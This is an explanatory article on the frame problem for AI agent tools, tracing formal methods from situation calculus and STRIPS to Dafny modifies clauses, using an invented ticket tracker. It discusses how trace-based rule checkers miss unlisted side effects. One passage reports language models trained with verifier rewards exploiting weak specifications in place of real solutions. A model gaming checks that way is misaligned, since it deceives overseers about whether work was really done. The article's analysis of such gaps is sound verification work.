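# The frame problem for AI agent tools: specifying what a tool call leaves unchanged

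## What does it mean to say that a tool call changed nothing else?

A language-model agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to look up a reservation, edit a file or close a support ticket. A tool's builder can usually state in one line what a call should change. Stating that the call changes nothing else is harder, and finding out whether that is true is harder still. Researchers in logic-based AI met the same difficulty when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. They have called it the frame problem since John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's 1969 work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* takes as its starting point. The frame is the part of the world that an action leaves unchanged.

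### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs other software to carry out requests in that text. A tool call is such a request in structured form. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to language models, defines a tool by a unique name, a schema for the arguments it accepts and, optionally, a plain-language description. A call consists of little more than the name and the arguments. In a sample request on the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), the tool is `search` and the only argument is the query "otters". The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. The software behind the tool does the work and returns a result, which the model reads before it produces its next output.

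An agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it leads to, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out. People who supervise agents therefore tend to watch the record of those calls, called the trace. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that checks an agent's plans against formal rules before the agent acts on them, defines a trace as a sequence of entries, each holding the tool, its arguments and the result.

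In the same definition, each call may also read or change an external environment, such as a database, but the trace records only the returned result, not the state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction in testing agents. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the tester still has to check the database for a reservation.

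### State, effects and specifications

State means the values, at one moment, of everything that a specification can refer to. What that includes depends on the system. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the business software ServiceNow, defines state as every record in every table of the database. That definition would be too narrow for a tool that sends messages. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classes sending an email as a destructive action, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because nobody can take the email back once the recipients have read it. State here therefore includes sent messages as well as records and files.

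An effect is any change of state that a call causes. A call that only looks something up has none, or should have none.

A tool's specification states what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what must hold after it (the postcondition). In an example from He et al., a payment tool's precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method valid, and its postcondition is that the caller gets a confirmation number back. Such a pair is usually written as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, named after Tony Hoare, who set out the underlying method of proof in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. It guarantees nothing about the result if C never finishes.

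A side effect is an effect that the call's specification does not list. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and does not depend on harm or intention. Even a harmless log entry is a side effect if the specification omits it, but deleting a whole archive is not one if the specification lists the deletion. A frame condition is a statement in the specification of what the call leaves unchanged, such as "all other tickets keep their status". Many specifications contain no frame conditions.

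### The ticket tracker

Later sections return to this invented example. A company keeps its support requests in a tracker, and an agent has a tool, `close_ticket(t)`, with a one-line specification: after the call, ticket t is closed. The tracker holds three open tickets, T1, T2 and T3. Someone has linked T2 to T1 as a duplicate. T1 used to have the key OPS-7, and a request for OPS-7 still brings up T1. A counter on the front page shows the number of open tickets, currently three. Several people watch T1, so they get an email when its status changes. One of them has an email address outside the company.

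The agent calls `close_ticket(T1)` and gets back the result "T1 closed". In the tracker, rather more has happened.

| Part of the state | Before the call | After the call | Does the specification list a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of T1, also known as OPS-7 | open | closed | yes |
| Status of T2 | open | closed | no |
| Status of T3 | open | open | no |
| Counter of open tickets | 3 | 1 | no |
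| Emails to T1's watchers about the closure | none | sent, one of them to an outside address | no |

T2 closed because the tracker has a rule that closes duplicate tickets together. This is an indirect effect, which follows from the direct effect through some rule or link in the world. The counter fell by two because two tickets closed. OPS-7 is a case of aliasing, where two names refer to the same thing. Anyone who looks up OPS-7 after the call will find it closed, though the agent never used that name.

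This happens in ordinary software. According to the manual for Zendesk, a customer-support product, staff can link many "incident" tickets to one "problem" ticket. When they solve the problem ticket, the software marks every linked incident as solved and copies the closing comment to those that were still unsolved. Reopening the problem ticket does not reopen the incidents, so reversing the call would not restore the earlier state. In Jira, another widely used tracker, an issue that moves between projects several times accumulates old keys, and Atlassian's *Moved Issues no longer redirect from previous Issue key or URL* explains that all of them should lead to the current one.

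A tool call can also make far more unlisted changes than in the invented tracker. Gupta and colleagues print the log of one ServiceNow update involving an incident record. It lists 78 new entries and ten modifications across four tables, 88 changes in all. Such a log, called a state diff, lists the differences between two snapshots of the state. The researchers left backend system tables out of their logs to keep them manageable, since some actions cause hundreds of further changes there.

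### A loose and a tight reading

The specification "afterwards, ticket t is closed" has two readings. On the loose reading, t must be closed after the call, but anything may have happened to the rest of the tracker. On the tight reading, t must be closed and nothing else may have changed.

The real tool satisfies the loose reading, since T1 is closed. It violates the tight reading because it also closed T2, changed the counter and sent emails. Closing OPS-7 is not a further violation, because the tight reading concerns the ticket, whatever it is called, and OPS-7 is another name for T1.

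The three tickets can each be open or closed, which gives eight possible combinations of statuses. The four in which T1 is closed satisfy the loose reading. If all three tickets were open to begin with, only the combination in which T1 is closed and T2 and T3 are open satisfies the tight reading. In a tracker with a hundred tickets, 2 to the power of 99 combinations satisfy the loose reading and still only one satisfies the tight reading. Closing every ticket also satisfies the loose reading, so a tool that did this whenever someone asked it to close one ticket would meet its specification.

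A Hoare triple, taken at its word, has the loose reading. Written as a triple, the specification for T1 is

{T1 exists} close_ticket(T1) {T1 is closed}

and it leaves open what becomes of T2 and T3. Now add one fact about another ticket to both sides:

{T1 exists and T3 is open} close_ticket(T1) {T1 is closed and T3 is open}

This triple is true of the real tool, but it would be false with T2 in place of T3. Neither result follows from the one-line specification. A person can tell the two cases apart only by knowing about the link between T1 and T2 and the rule that acts on it.

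Most readers nonetheless assume the tight reading, usually without noticing. Someone who learns that all three tickets were open and that the agent then closed T1 will say, if asked, that T2 and T3 are still open. This is sensible, because most actions leave most things unchanged, and a colleague who reports closing a ticket does not list the tickets that still exist. People who write specifications make the same assumption, partly because they have no compact way to state it. *"And nothing else"* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) traced the length and clumsiness of many formal specifications to the lack of a way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else".

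Taken literally, though, the tight reading is stricter than these readers would want on reflection. If T1 closed and the counter still showed three, the counter would be wrong. People would probably disagree about T2, since a support manager may be glad that duplicates close together, but the customer who filed T2 may have included a separate question. The email to the outside address could be routine or a leak. The one-line specification doesn't distinguish between these three effects because it mentions none of them.

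### What a rule over a trace can show

The difference matters in practice for agents because much of the work on making them safe consists of checking traces against rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states, has become the dominant language for such rules. One of its examples forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated itself. *AgentLTL* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a search came before the agent's final answer. Under a rule from He and colleagues, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already called a tool to check whether the passenger has flown any part of that reservation, and the tool reported that no flight had been flown.

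Suppose a trace shows that check, then several other calls, then the cancellation. The trace satisfies the rule, but the airline cares whether the reservation was still unflown when the agent cancelled it. To conclude that from the trace, we also have to assume that nothing between the check and the cancellation changed the answer. The specifications of the calls in between may not list such a change, but on the loose reading it could still have happened. We can therefore draw a conclusion about the world from a rule checked against a trace only if the things the specifications don't list stayed the same.

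Suppose the company using the ticket tracker requires the agent to read a ticket before closing it and to get approval before sending anything outside the company. The trace shows only that the agent read T1 and then closed it. A checker that goes through this trace will report that the agent kept both rules, because it read T1 before closing it and made no call that sends a message. But closing T1 also closed T2, which the agent never read, and sent an outsider an email that nobody approved.

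A better rule for checking the same trace would not have caught this. If the agent made the same two calls in a second tracker, where closing T1 changed nothing else, it would get the same two results. The traces would be identical, even though the company's rules would hold in the second tracker and fail in the first. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes a form of transaction for agents' tool calls, makes the general point that if a checking mechanism cannot distinguish a history that breaks the rules from one that keeps them, it cannot reliably decide whether to allow the side effect.

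## How did researchers in logic-based AI state what an action leaves alone?

Researchers in logic-based AI wanted programs that could work out the results of actions by deduction. Such a program has no common sense, so if closing T1 leaves T3 open, some formula or convention has to supply that fact. Researchers tried several ways of doing this between 1969 and the early 1990s. The later ways are far shorter than the first, but they rely on an assumption about the world that can be false.

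### Effect axioms and frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes worked in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing a changing world. A situation is the state of the world at one moment or, in later versions, the sequence of actions that led up to it. A fluent is a fact that can vary from one situation to another. For example, Open(T1, s) means that ticket T1 is open in situation s. do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

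An effect axiom states what an action changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples: after Paint(x, c), object x has colour c, and after Move(x, p), object x is at position p. Suppose a red block is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The two axioms entail that the block is now in the garden but not, as common sense would suggest, that it is still blue. A conclusion follows by deduction only if it is true in every possible world that satisfies the axioms, and both axioms hold in a world where moving a block turns it green.

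One can rule out such worlds by adding frame axioms. A frame axiom is a formula specifying that one action leaves one fact unchanged, for instance that an object which had colour c before a move still has colour c after it.

McCarthy and Hayes found that they needed such axioms when they tried to prove that a very simple plan would work. Schubert (1990) recounts the plan in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*: look up someone's telephone number and dial it. Their axioms did not guarantee that the caller's telephone would still exist after the lookup, so they added that the caller still has the telephone and that the other person has not gone anywhere. Schubert points out that such additions are implausible in a world with several agents, since the other person may well go out while the caller is looking up the number. A ticket tracker that several people use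 at once also has several agents.

The more famous complaint about frame axioms was how many were needed. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, its specification covers 50 facts, and each tool changes three of them. Stating the changes takes 20 × 3 = 60 effect axioms. Each tool leaves the other 47 facts alone, so stating what stays the same takes 20 × 47 = 940 frame axioms. In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, Soutchanski (2025) gets roughly double the number of frame axioms because he counts one for a fact that stays true and another for a fact that stays false, which would bring the total in this example to 1,880.

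Nearly all of these axioms state obvious facts, so they are tedious to write. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides that an object keeps its colour when someone uses the phone or when Canada elects a new prime minister. One merit of frame axioms is that forgetting one does not make the program derive anything false. The program only fails to derive something true, such as that T3 is still open.

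### STRIPS

STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson presented in 1971, used no frame axioms. In its simplest form, the method keeps a list of facts that describe the world. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. To work out an action's result, the program removes the facts on the delete list, adds those on the add list and leaves all other facts unchanged.

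For `close_ticket(T1)`, the delete list would contain "T1 is open" and the add list "T1 is closed". The entry for T3 stays the same because the program never modifies it. This takes little computation, since the work depends on how many facts change rather than how many are stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses Drew McDermott's name for this approach, the "sleeping dog" strategy.

The strategy is correct only if the two lists contain every change. If the lists for `close_ticket(T1)` leave out the closing of T2, the program's description will still contain "T2 is open" after the real tracker has closed it. The convention is built into the updating procedure, so the action descriptions do not state it. A reader cannot tell from a short add list whether its author checked the rest of the tracker or never thought about it.

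### Persistence by default

Other researchers tried to put the convention into the logic itself. They wanted to state what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the common sense law of inertia, that an action does not change a fact unless there is evidence that it does. This rule has open-ended exceptions, so it must be possible to withdraw its conclusions. For example, we should conclude that a moved block keeps its colour, but withdraw that conclusion if we learn that someone moved it into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a formula to a classical theory never removes a conclusion.

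Raymond Reiter proposed a rule for inferring what an action leaves unchanged. The abstract of Reiter (1978), *On Reasoning by Default*, lists a "frame default for causal worlds", and in 1980 he gave such rules a precise logic. Under the frame default, one may conclude that a fact still holds after an action if it held before and assuming that it still holds leads to no contradiction. This is circular because whether an assumption leads to a contradiction depends on what else one has concluded by default. Reiter dealt with the circularity by defining an extension, a set of conclusions that stays the same when one applies the defaults relative to it. A theory can have several extensions, and only conclusions that belong to all of them are safe to draw.

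McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, works with a predicate for abnormal cases:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

If fact f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. Whoever writes the axioms states the abnormal cases they know about. Circumscription then considers only the models (the possible worlds that satisfy the axioms) in which the set of abnormal cases cannot be made smaller. A conclusion follows if it is true in all of these minimal models. Researchers hoped that nothing would then change without a reason.

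Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a small example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. A person is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits a while and shoots. Under the axioms, loading the gun makes it loaded, and waiting has no effect. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, so the shot is abnormal with respect to their being alive. Any fact persists through an action unless the action is abnormal with respect to it.

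Reasoning forward in time gives the intended model. The gun is loaded after the first step, and nothing forces an abnormality during the wait, so it stays loaded and the shot kills the person. But one can also reason backward, starting from the assumption that the shot is not abnormal and the person survives it. Then the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so the abnormal event must have been the gun becoming unloaded during the wait.

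| | Gun after loading | Gun after waiting | Person after the shot | The only abnormal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | loaded | loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Second model | loaded | not loaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each model has exactly one abnormal case, and the axioms do not allow a model with none, so both are minimal. A conclusion follows only if it is true in both models, so one cannot conclude that the person is dead.

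The airline example in the previous section has the same structure. The agent checks that a passenger has not flown, makes some other calls and then cancels the reservation. The other calls, which correspond to the wait, have no specified effect on the reservation, but minimizing the total amount of change may not be enough to prove that the reservation was still unflown at the end.

Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes when they restated the example in Reiter's default logic. They discussed a repair by Yoav Shoham, who preferred models in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. That preference removes the second model, because the wait comes before the shot. Hanks and McDermott objected that the conclusion then depended entirely on this preference, which would not suit every case. If several years passed before the shot, one could reasonably think the gun was no longer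 loaded.

*The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, by Lifschitz, argues that Hanks and McDermott's result was narrower than many people thought. They had put McCarthy's abnormality predicate into default logic and had not tested Reiter's frame default. Researchers later used the frame default successfully in logic programs, where an effect is a one-way rule. Given a loaded gun and a shot, such a program derives that the person is dead. It does not reason backward from the person's survival to an unloaded gun. No rule derives that the gun became unloaded, so the gun stays loaded by default.

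Default persistence has another weakness, which one-way rules do not remove. Schubert describes a robot that drops an object. Under the effect axiom, the object breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. Minimising change implies that the object did not break, and therefore that it was not fragile. The same could happen with the ticket tracker. If closing a ticket emails the watchers when notifications are on, and the specification's author does not know the setting, minimising change implies that no email went out and that notifications are off.

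### Successor state axioms

Another approach is to state what could have changed each fact, instead of what each action leaves alone. Schubert, building on work by Andrew Haas, wrote such statements as "explanation closure axioms". Under one of these axioms, if a robot held an object before an action and does not hold it afterwards, the action was putting the object down or dropping it. If the robot only walked across the room, it must therefore still be holding the object, and no axiom about walking is needed. Later work applied the same idea to procedures in computer programs.

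In 1991 Reiter showed how to derive such axioms from the effect axioms and combine the two. The result is one successor state axiom for each fluent. Soutchanski gives the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ for all those under which it makes F false. Under the axiom, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

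Suppose that creating or reopening a ticket makes it open and that closing it is the only thing that makes it stop being open. The axiom for "ticket t is open" is then:

Open(t, do(a, s)) ↔ a = create(t) ∨ a = reopen(t) ∨ (Open(t, s) ∧ a ≠ close(t))

To find out whether T3 is open after the agent closes T1, we substitute T3 for t and close(T1) for a. The action was not create(T3) or reopen(T3), so the first two conditions fail. But T3 was open before, and close(T1) is a different action from close(T3), because T1 and T3 are different tickets. So T3 is still open. The same argument would work if the agent had searched the tracker, added a comment or called any other tool, because a can be any action, including those that don't appear in the axiom.

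For 50 facts, 50 successor state axioms replace both the 940 frame axioms and the 60 effect axioms. Soutchanski's count also includes one precondition axiom per action, which brings the total to 70, not counting the axioms saying that differently named actions are different. The successor state axioms are also short, because the 20 tools make 60 changes between them, an average of 1.2 causes per fact. Someone who adds a tool that changes three existing facts has to revise only three of the 50 successor state axioms.

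This makes the description short but not necessarily quick to use. A program that needs the whole state after a call may still have to go through all 50 axioms, including those for facts that stay the same. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) credits successor state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem and offers a different kind of axiom for the inferential part.

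### What happens when a cause is missing

A successor state axiom is true only if it lists every way the fact can change. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes it as the condition that the known effect axioms cover all the ways the changes in question can come about. It is an assumption about the world, and the logic provides no way to check it.

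The axiom for open tickets above fails this condition. With T2 for t and close(T1) for a, it implies that T2 is still open, because T2 was open before, close(T1) is not close(T2), and nobody created or reopened anything. But in the tracker, T2 is closed. The deduction is valid and the axioms are consistent, but one of them omits the rule that closes duplicates.

A missing frame axiom for T3 left a program unable to determine whether T3 was open, but an omission here can make it prove something false. If the duplicate rule is missing, the program proves that T2 is open when it is not. Explanation closure, STRIPS and default persistence carry the same risk, because all these methods save space by assuming that anything not listed as changed stays the same.

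The missing cause may be something the agent didn't do. A colleague may close T3 by hand, or a nightly job may close every ticket that has been inactive for a month. For the axiom to be true of a tracker where this happens, it has to include these events as actions too.

The title of Reiter's 1991 paper calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains the "sometimes" by noting that the method, in its basic form, requires actions to happen one at a time, take no time, and have definite outcomes and no hidden indirect effects.

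### Indirect effects

The closing of T2 and the fall in the counter are both indirect effects. Working out such effects without listing them all by hand is known as the ramification problem. The most direct treatment is to trace the effects in advance and write them into the successor state axioms. Let Duplicate(t, u, s) mean that someone has linked ticket t to ticket u as a duplicate. The corrected axiom is:

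Open(t, do(a, s)) ↔ a = create(t) ∨ a = reopen(t) ∨ (Open(t, s) ∧ a ≠ close(t) ∧ ¬∃u (a = close(u) ∧ Duplicate(t, u, s)))

The new part requires that the action did not close any ticket u that t duplicates. With this addition, the axiom gives the right answer for T2. The counter needs no successor state axiom, because one can define it as the number of tickets open in a situation.

This works as long as someone can trace all the consequences of each rule. If T2 had a duplicate of its own, and the tracker closed that too, the corrected axiom would miss the change because it covers only duplicates one link away. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that whoever writes the effect axioms has managed to include every indirect effect. He adds that arbitrary constraints between facts are difficult to handle, though dependencies that don't form a cycle cause no trouble.

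Ideally, one would state the tracker's rule once and let the logic derive the consequences, but an ordinary logical formula is a poor way to state it. Suppose the constraint is "a duplicate of a closed ticket is closed", and the agent closes T1, which has T2 as a duplicate. The constraint is satisfied if T2 closes, but also if T2 stays open and the link between the two tickets disappears. Each outcome involves one further change, so minimising change does not decide between them. The constraint does not specify that closing T1 affects T2 rather than the link.

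One-way rules supply that information. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program for the system that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. Its developers wanted to check whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. They stated only the direct effect of flipping a switch, that the switch changes position. The program derived the indirect effects from separate rules describing the equipment, and the frame default kept everything else unchanged. According to Lifschitz, they chose this approach because explanation closure does not extend easily to actions with indirect effects.

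For the tracker, one would write a rule that closing a ticket closes its duplicates. The program would then conclude that T2 closes and the link stays, without an entry for T2 under `close_ticket`. Whoever writes the rule would still have to know that the tracker works this way. The engineers who built the shuttle's equipment could describe it, but a person who writes a tool on top of someone else's ticket tracker may never have seen its list of automations.

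The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this technical frame problem as more or less solved. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor have used the same name for the wider problem of how a thinker with many beliefs could tell which ones are relevant and need revising after an action. The methods above do not address this wider problem, because they apply only after someone has decided which facts and causes to write down.

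### Language models that track states

A language model can predict the result of an action without any of these formalisms. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested how well models do this on plain-language planning puzzles in which blocks are stacked or trucks carry crates between depots. Their method calls the model once for each action, giving it the current state, the action and a description of what actions do. The model has to return the new state of every object. Unlike a STRIPS program, which leaves unchanged facts in place, the model has to write them all out again after every step and can get any of them wrong.

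The step-by-step method often helped. On questions about the effects of actions in one of the puzzle worlds, GPT-4o answered 45.5% correctly when given only the problem and 91.3% with the method. But on tracking the full state of another world, its score fell from 80% to 53.3% with the method. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections between locations in that world made it hard for the model to pick out and update the relevant facts.

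Wu and Liu examined wrong answers from their own method and from ordinary prompting. The models sometimes changed the states of objects unrelated to an action, and sometimes failed to change an object that should have changed. They also missed indirect effects. After a block moved from the top of another block to the table, a model recorded that the moved block had nothing on it but failed to record the same for the block it had been on. Wu and Liu do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

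They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. Models have improved much since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would make such mistakes. But better tracking would not remove the need for a complete description. A model that applied the one-line specification of `close_ticket` without error would still report that T2 was open if it had not been given the duplicate rule.

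## How do software specifications say "and nothing else changes"?

Software engineers ran into the frame problem when they began to write formal specifications for procedures. A procedure is a named piece of code that other code can call, much as an agent calls a tool. If its postcondition describes only the intended change, the specification allows anything else to change too. *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications* (Borgida, 1992) sorts the remedies into two families. Some give specification writers a shorter way to write frame conditions. Others build the assumption that things stay the same into the meaning of the specification language.

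### Enrolling one student

Borgida and colleagues showed the problem on a university's records, where a procedure called enrolInCourse adds a student to a course. In simplified form, with a prime marking a value after the call, the short specification is:

```
enrolInCourse(s, c)
  requires  |enrolled(c)| < limit(c)
  ensures   enrolled′(c) = enrolled(c) ∪ {s}
```

Here enrolled(c) is the set of students on course c, and limit(c) is the number of places. The course must have a free place before the call, and afterwards it has the same students as before, plus s.

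The postcondition mentions only the students in Logic, so code that adds Ana to Logic and also deletes Ben's grade in Algebra still satisfies the specification.

Few programmers would do this on purpose, but the gap matters more when software searches for any code that a checker will accept. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. A missing frame condition is one such weakness, though Tan's finding is about weak specifications in general.

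The loose reading also gets in the way when the code is correct. Suppose the university wants to prove that no course ever has more students than places:

|enrolled(c)| ≤ limit(c), for every course c

To prove this, one assumes that it holds before a call to enrolInCourse and shows that it still holds afterwards. The call adds at most one student to Logic, which had a free place, but the specification also allows the call to lower Logic's limit or add fifty students to Algebra. The proof therefore fails, even if the real code does neither.

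The full specification adds frame conditions to the postcondition:

```
enrolled′(d) = enrolled(d)    for every course d other than c
limit′(d)    = limit(d)       for every course d
grade′(u, d) = grade(u, d)    for every student u and course d
address′(u)  = address(u)     for every student u
```

The proof now works. Logic has at most one more student and the same limit, and every other course has the same students and limit as before. This proof uses only the first two conditions, but other proofs may need the rest. Real university records also have many more attributes.

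Borgida and colleagues also found such specifications difficult to change. If someone adds a record of fees to a system with 30 procedures, and two of the procedures change that record, the specifications of the other 28 each need a new line stating that fees stay the same.

Often the author cannot write all these lines, because some of the unchanged state belongs to software the author has never seen. In an example from Kassios's *The dynamic frames theory* (2011), a procedure adds 1 to a variable x. Another programmer sets y to 0, calls the procedure and wants to conclude that y is still 0. The procedure's author may have known nothing about y. The builder of `close_ticket` may likewise know nothing about the files, calendars and mailboxes of the companies that install the tool.

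### Listing what may change

Specifications usually get around this with a modifies clause, which lists what a procedure may change. The specification language treats everything else as unchanged, so a caller can apply the clause even to variables its author didn't know about. As Leino explains in *Data groups* (1998), if the clause is "modifies x" and the caller also has a variable z, the caller can conclude that the call leaves z unchanged.

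Specification languages have several notations for this purpose.

| Language | What the author writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the symbol Ξ before the name of a group of variables | every variable in the group stays the same |
| VDM | a list of outside variables, with "rd" for read or "wr" for write | only the "wr" variables can change |
| Larch | "modifies at most" and a list of objects | no other existing object changes |
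| COLD | "MOD" and a list of variable parts of the state | no other part changes |
| Dafny | "modifies" and a set of objects or single fields | no other existing object or field changes |

Unlike the others, Z marks what stays the same, using the symbol Ξ. This notation saves work only if the specification writer has grouped the variables so that procedures leave whole groups unchanged.

In Dafny, the tight version of the specification for `close_ticket` is:

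```
method CloseTicket(t: Ticket)
  modifies t`status
  ensures t.status == Closed
```

The second line lets the method write to the status field of t and to no other existing field. If the verifier accepts the code, a caller who closes T1 can conclude that T3 is still open, as long as T1 and T3 are different objects. With the broader clause `modifies t`, the method could also change the ticket's title and owner unless the postcondition ruled out each of those changes.

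According to the Dafny manual, a method without a modifies clause has an empty list of objects it may change. If an author forgets the clause and the code changes an existing object, the verifier reports an error instead of accepting a loose specification.

The real tracker does not meet the specification above, since closing T1 also closes T2 and lowers the counter. An accurate clause has to include both:

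```
  modifies t`status, t.duplicates, tracker`openCount
```

Here t.duplicates is the set of tickets that someone has linked to t as duplicates. Listing a whole object permits changes to all its fields, so the postcondition should also require that the duplicates keep their titles and owners.

The clause has no entry for the emails because Dafny's clauses cover only the heap, the memory that a program reaches through references. An author could model the mailbox as an object and list that object, but the verifier would then check the clause against the model rather than the mail server.

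Dafny also lets a method write freely to any object it has created. This is safe in a program's memory, because writing to a new object leaves existing objects unchanged. For a business database, the same exemption would be very large. Most of the changes in Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow log were new entries, and a new entry may immediately change a search result or a count elsewhere in the system.

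Languages differ on whether a procedure may change a field that its specification doesn't list as modifiable, then restore the old value before finishing. Dafny forbids this because "modifies" means "writes", while other languages, such as ACSL, allow it. Leino (1995), in *A myth in the modular specification of programs*, describes a case where restoring the visible value is not enough. A method tests whether an element belongs to a set by removing it, checking whether the set has shrunk and, if so, putting the element back. The set ends up unchanged, so an empty modifies clause looks correct. But if the set's implementation also counts additions and removals, both counters have gone up by one. Leino concludes that this implementation breaks its specification.

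An agent tool could make the same mistake by closing a ticket and reopening it to check whether the user has permission to close it. The status would be unchanged, but the watchers would have received two emails.

### Branches, combinations and subclasses

A modifies clause lists everything that a procedure may change under any circumstances. *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part I* (Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, 2013) defends this convention. The list is safe to use as long as it contains at least everything the procedure writes, and the list for two procedures run in sequence is often just the union of their lists.

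The convention loses information when a procedure has several branches. Suppose enrolInCourse puts the student on a waiting list if the course is full. The clause must then list both the enrolments and the waiting list. The specification also has to state that the waiting list stays the same if there was a free place, and that the enrolments stay the same if the course was full. This is the original frame problem on a smaller scale. If five branches each change a different item, the clause lists five items, and the branches need 5 × 4 = 20 further statements about what they leave unchanged.

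Frame conditions also cause trouble when an author builds a new specification from existing ones. Suppose switchCourse moves a student from course d to course c. The natural way to specify it, joining the full postconditions of enrolInCourse and dropCourse with "and", produces a contradiction. The frame condition of enrolInCourse requires every course other than c to keep its students, so the student must still be on d, but dropCourse requires the student to be off d.

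Replacing the frame conditions with modifies clauses does not help. If one clause permits changes only to c's enrolments and the other only to d's, a procedure that obeys both is not allowed to change either. Running dropCourse first and enrolInCourse afterwards avoids the contradiction, because each frame condition then applies only to its own step. But the specification then has to describe a sequence of steps, when the aim was to specify the result.

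Borgida and colleagues considered the problem particularly acute for object-oriented specifications with inheritance. A programmer can define a subclass, which inherits the data and procedures of its parent, adds data of its own and may replace some of the procedures. *Data groups* gives the example of an arcade game. Every object on the screen is a Sprite with coordinates x and y, and its procedure updatePosition has the clause "modifies x, y". A programmer then adds Hero, a subclass of Sprite that also has a velocity. Hero's version of updatePosition changes the velocity as well as the coordinates, which violates the inherited clause. Whoever wrote that clause could not have listed velocity, because the Sprite class does not include it.

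Leino rejects three ways of repairing this:

- A subclass can safely tighten the specification it inherits, but Hero would need to loosen it.
- A general permission for subclasses to change any data they add would be too broad. A procedure for looking up a monster's strength could then set the monster's age to zero, and in Leino's example the program would go on to divide by the age.
- Hero could add its velocity to the clause for updatePosition alone. But Sprite has another procedure, update, which calls updatePosition and whose clause would still omit the velocity. A verifier would then accept code that sets the hero's velocity to zero, calls update and relies on the velocity still being zero, although update may have changed it.

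Leino solves this by letting the clause name a data group, a set of variables that later programmers can add to. The clause for updatePosition becomes "modifies position", with x and y as members of the group. Whoever writes Hero declares the velocity a member too. The clause for update names a larger group that includes position, so the verifier now takes into account that update may change the velocity, and it catches the error. JML, a specification language for Java, also uses data groups. JML's *Data Groups* explains that they name a set of locations without exposing how a class represents its data.

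Something similar can happen to an agent's tools. Suppose a company installs an add-on that attaches a satisfaction survey to each ticket and sends it when the ticket closes. The author of `close_ticket` did not list surveys because the tracker had none at the time. If the clause had named a group for everything that closing a ticket may affect, the add-on's developer could have put the surveys in it. In Leino's setting, a program checker reads the source code and reports any change to a variable outside the group, but a company that buys an add-on usually has to rely on the developer to declare what it affects.

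### Listing the causes of each change

Reiter had published his successor state axioms two years before the first paper with Borgida and Mylopoulos, and the three authors brought the same idea to software. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, proposed explanation closure for procedures. The author of a specification lists, for each fact, the procedures that could have changed it. For the university's enrolments, if p is the procedure that ran, the axioms might be:

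s ∉ enrolled(c) ∧ s ∈ enrolled′(c) → p = enrolInCourse(s, c) ∨ ∃d p = switchCourse(s, d, c)

s ∈ enrolled(c) ∧ s ∉ enrolled′(c) → p = dropCourse(s, c) ∨ ∃d p = switchCourse(s, c, d)

Under these axioms, a student can join a course only through enrolInCourse or a switch into it, and leave only through dropCourse or a switch out of it. enrolInCourse(Ana, Logic) is neither dropCourse(Ben, Algebra) nor a switch of Ben's, so Ben is still on Algebra after it runs. The specification of enrolInCourse can therefore go back to its short form.

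The postcondition of switchCourse can now combine those of enrolInCourse and dropCourse, since neither contains a frame condition that the other could contradict. Branches are also easier to specify, because an axiom can include a condition. One such axiom is that a student joins a waiting list only if the procedure was enrolInCourse and the course was full. A programmer who adds data in a subclass writes new axioms for that data and leaves the parent's specifications unchanged.

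This approach works only if the author knows every procedure that can run and there are finitely many to list. A single team can meet this requirement for a program it controls, but doing so is much harder for an agent whose tools come from several companies.

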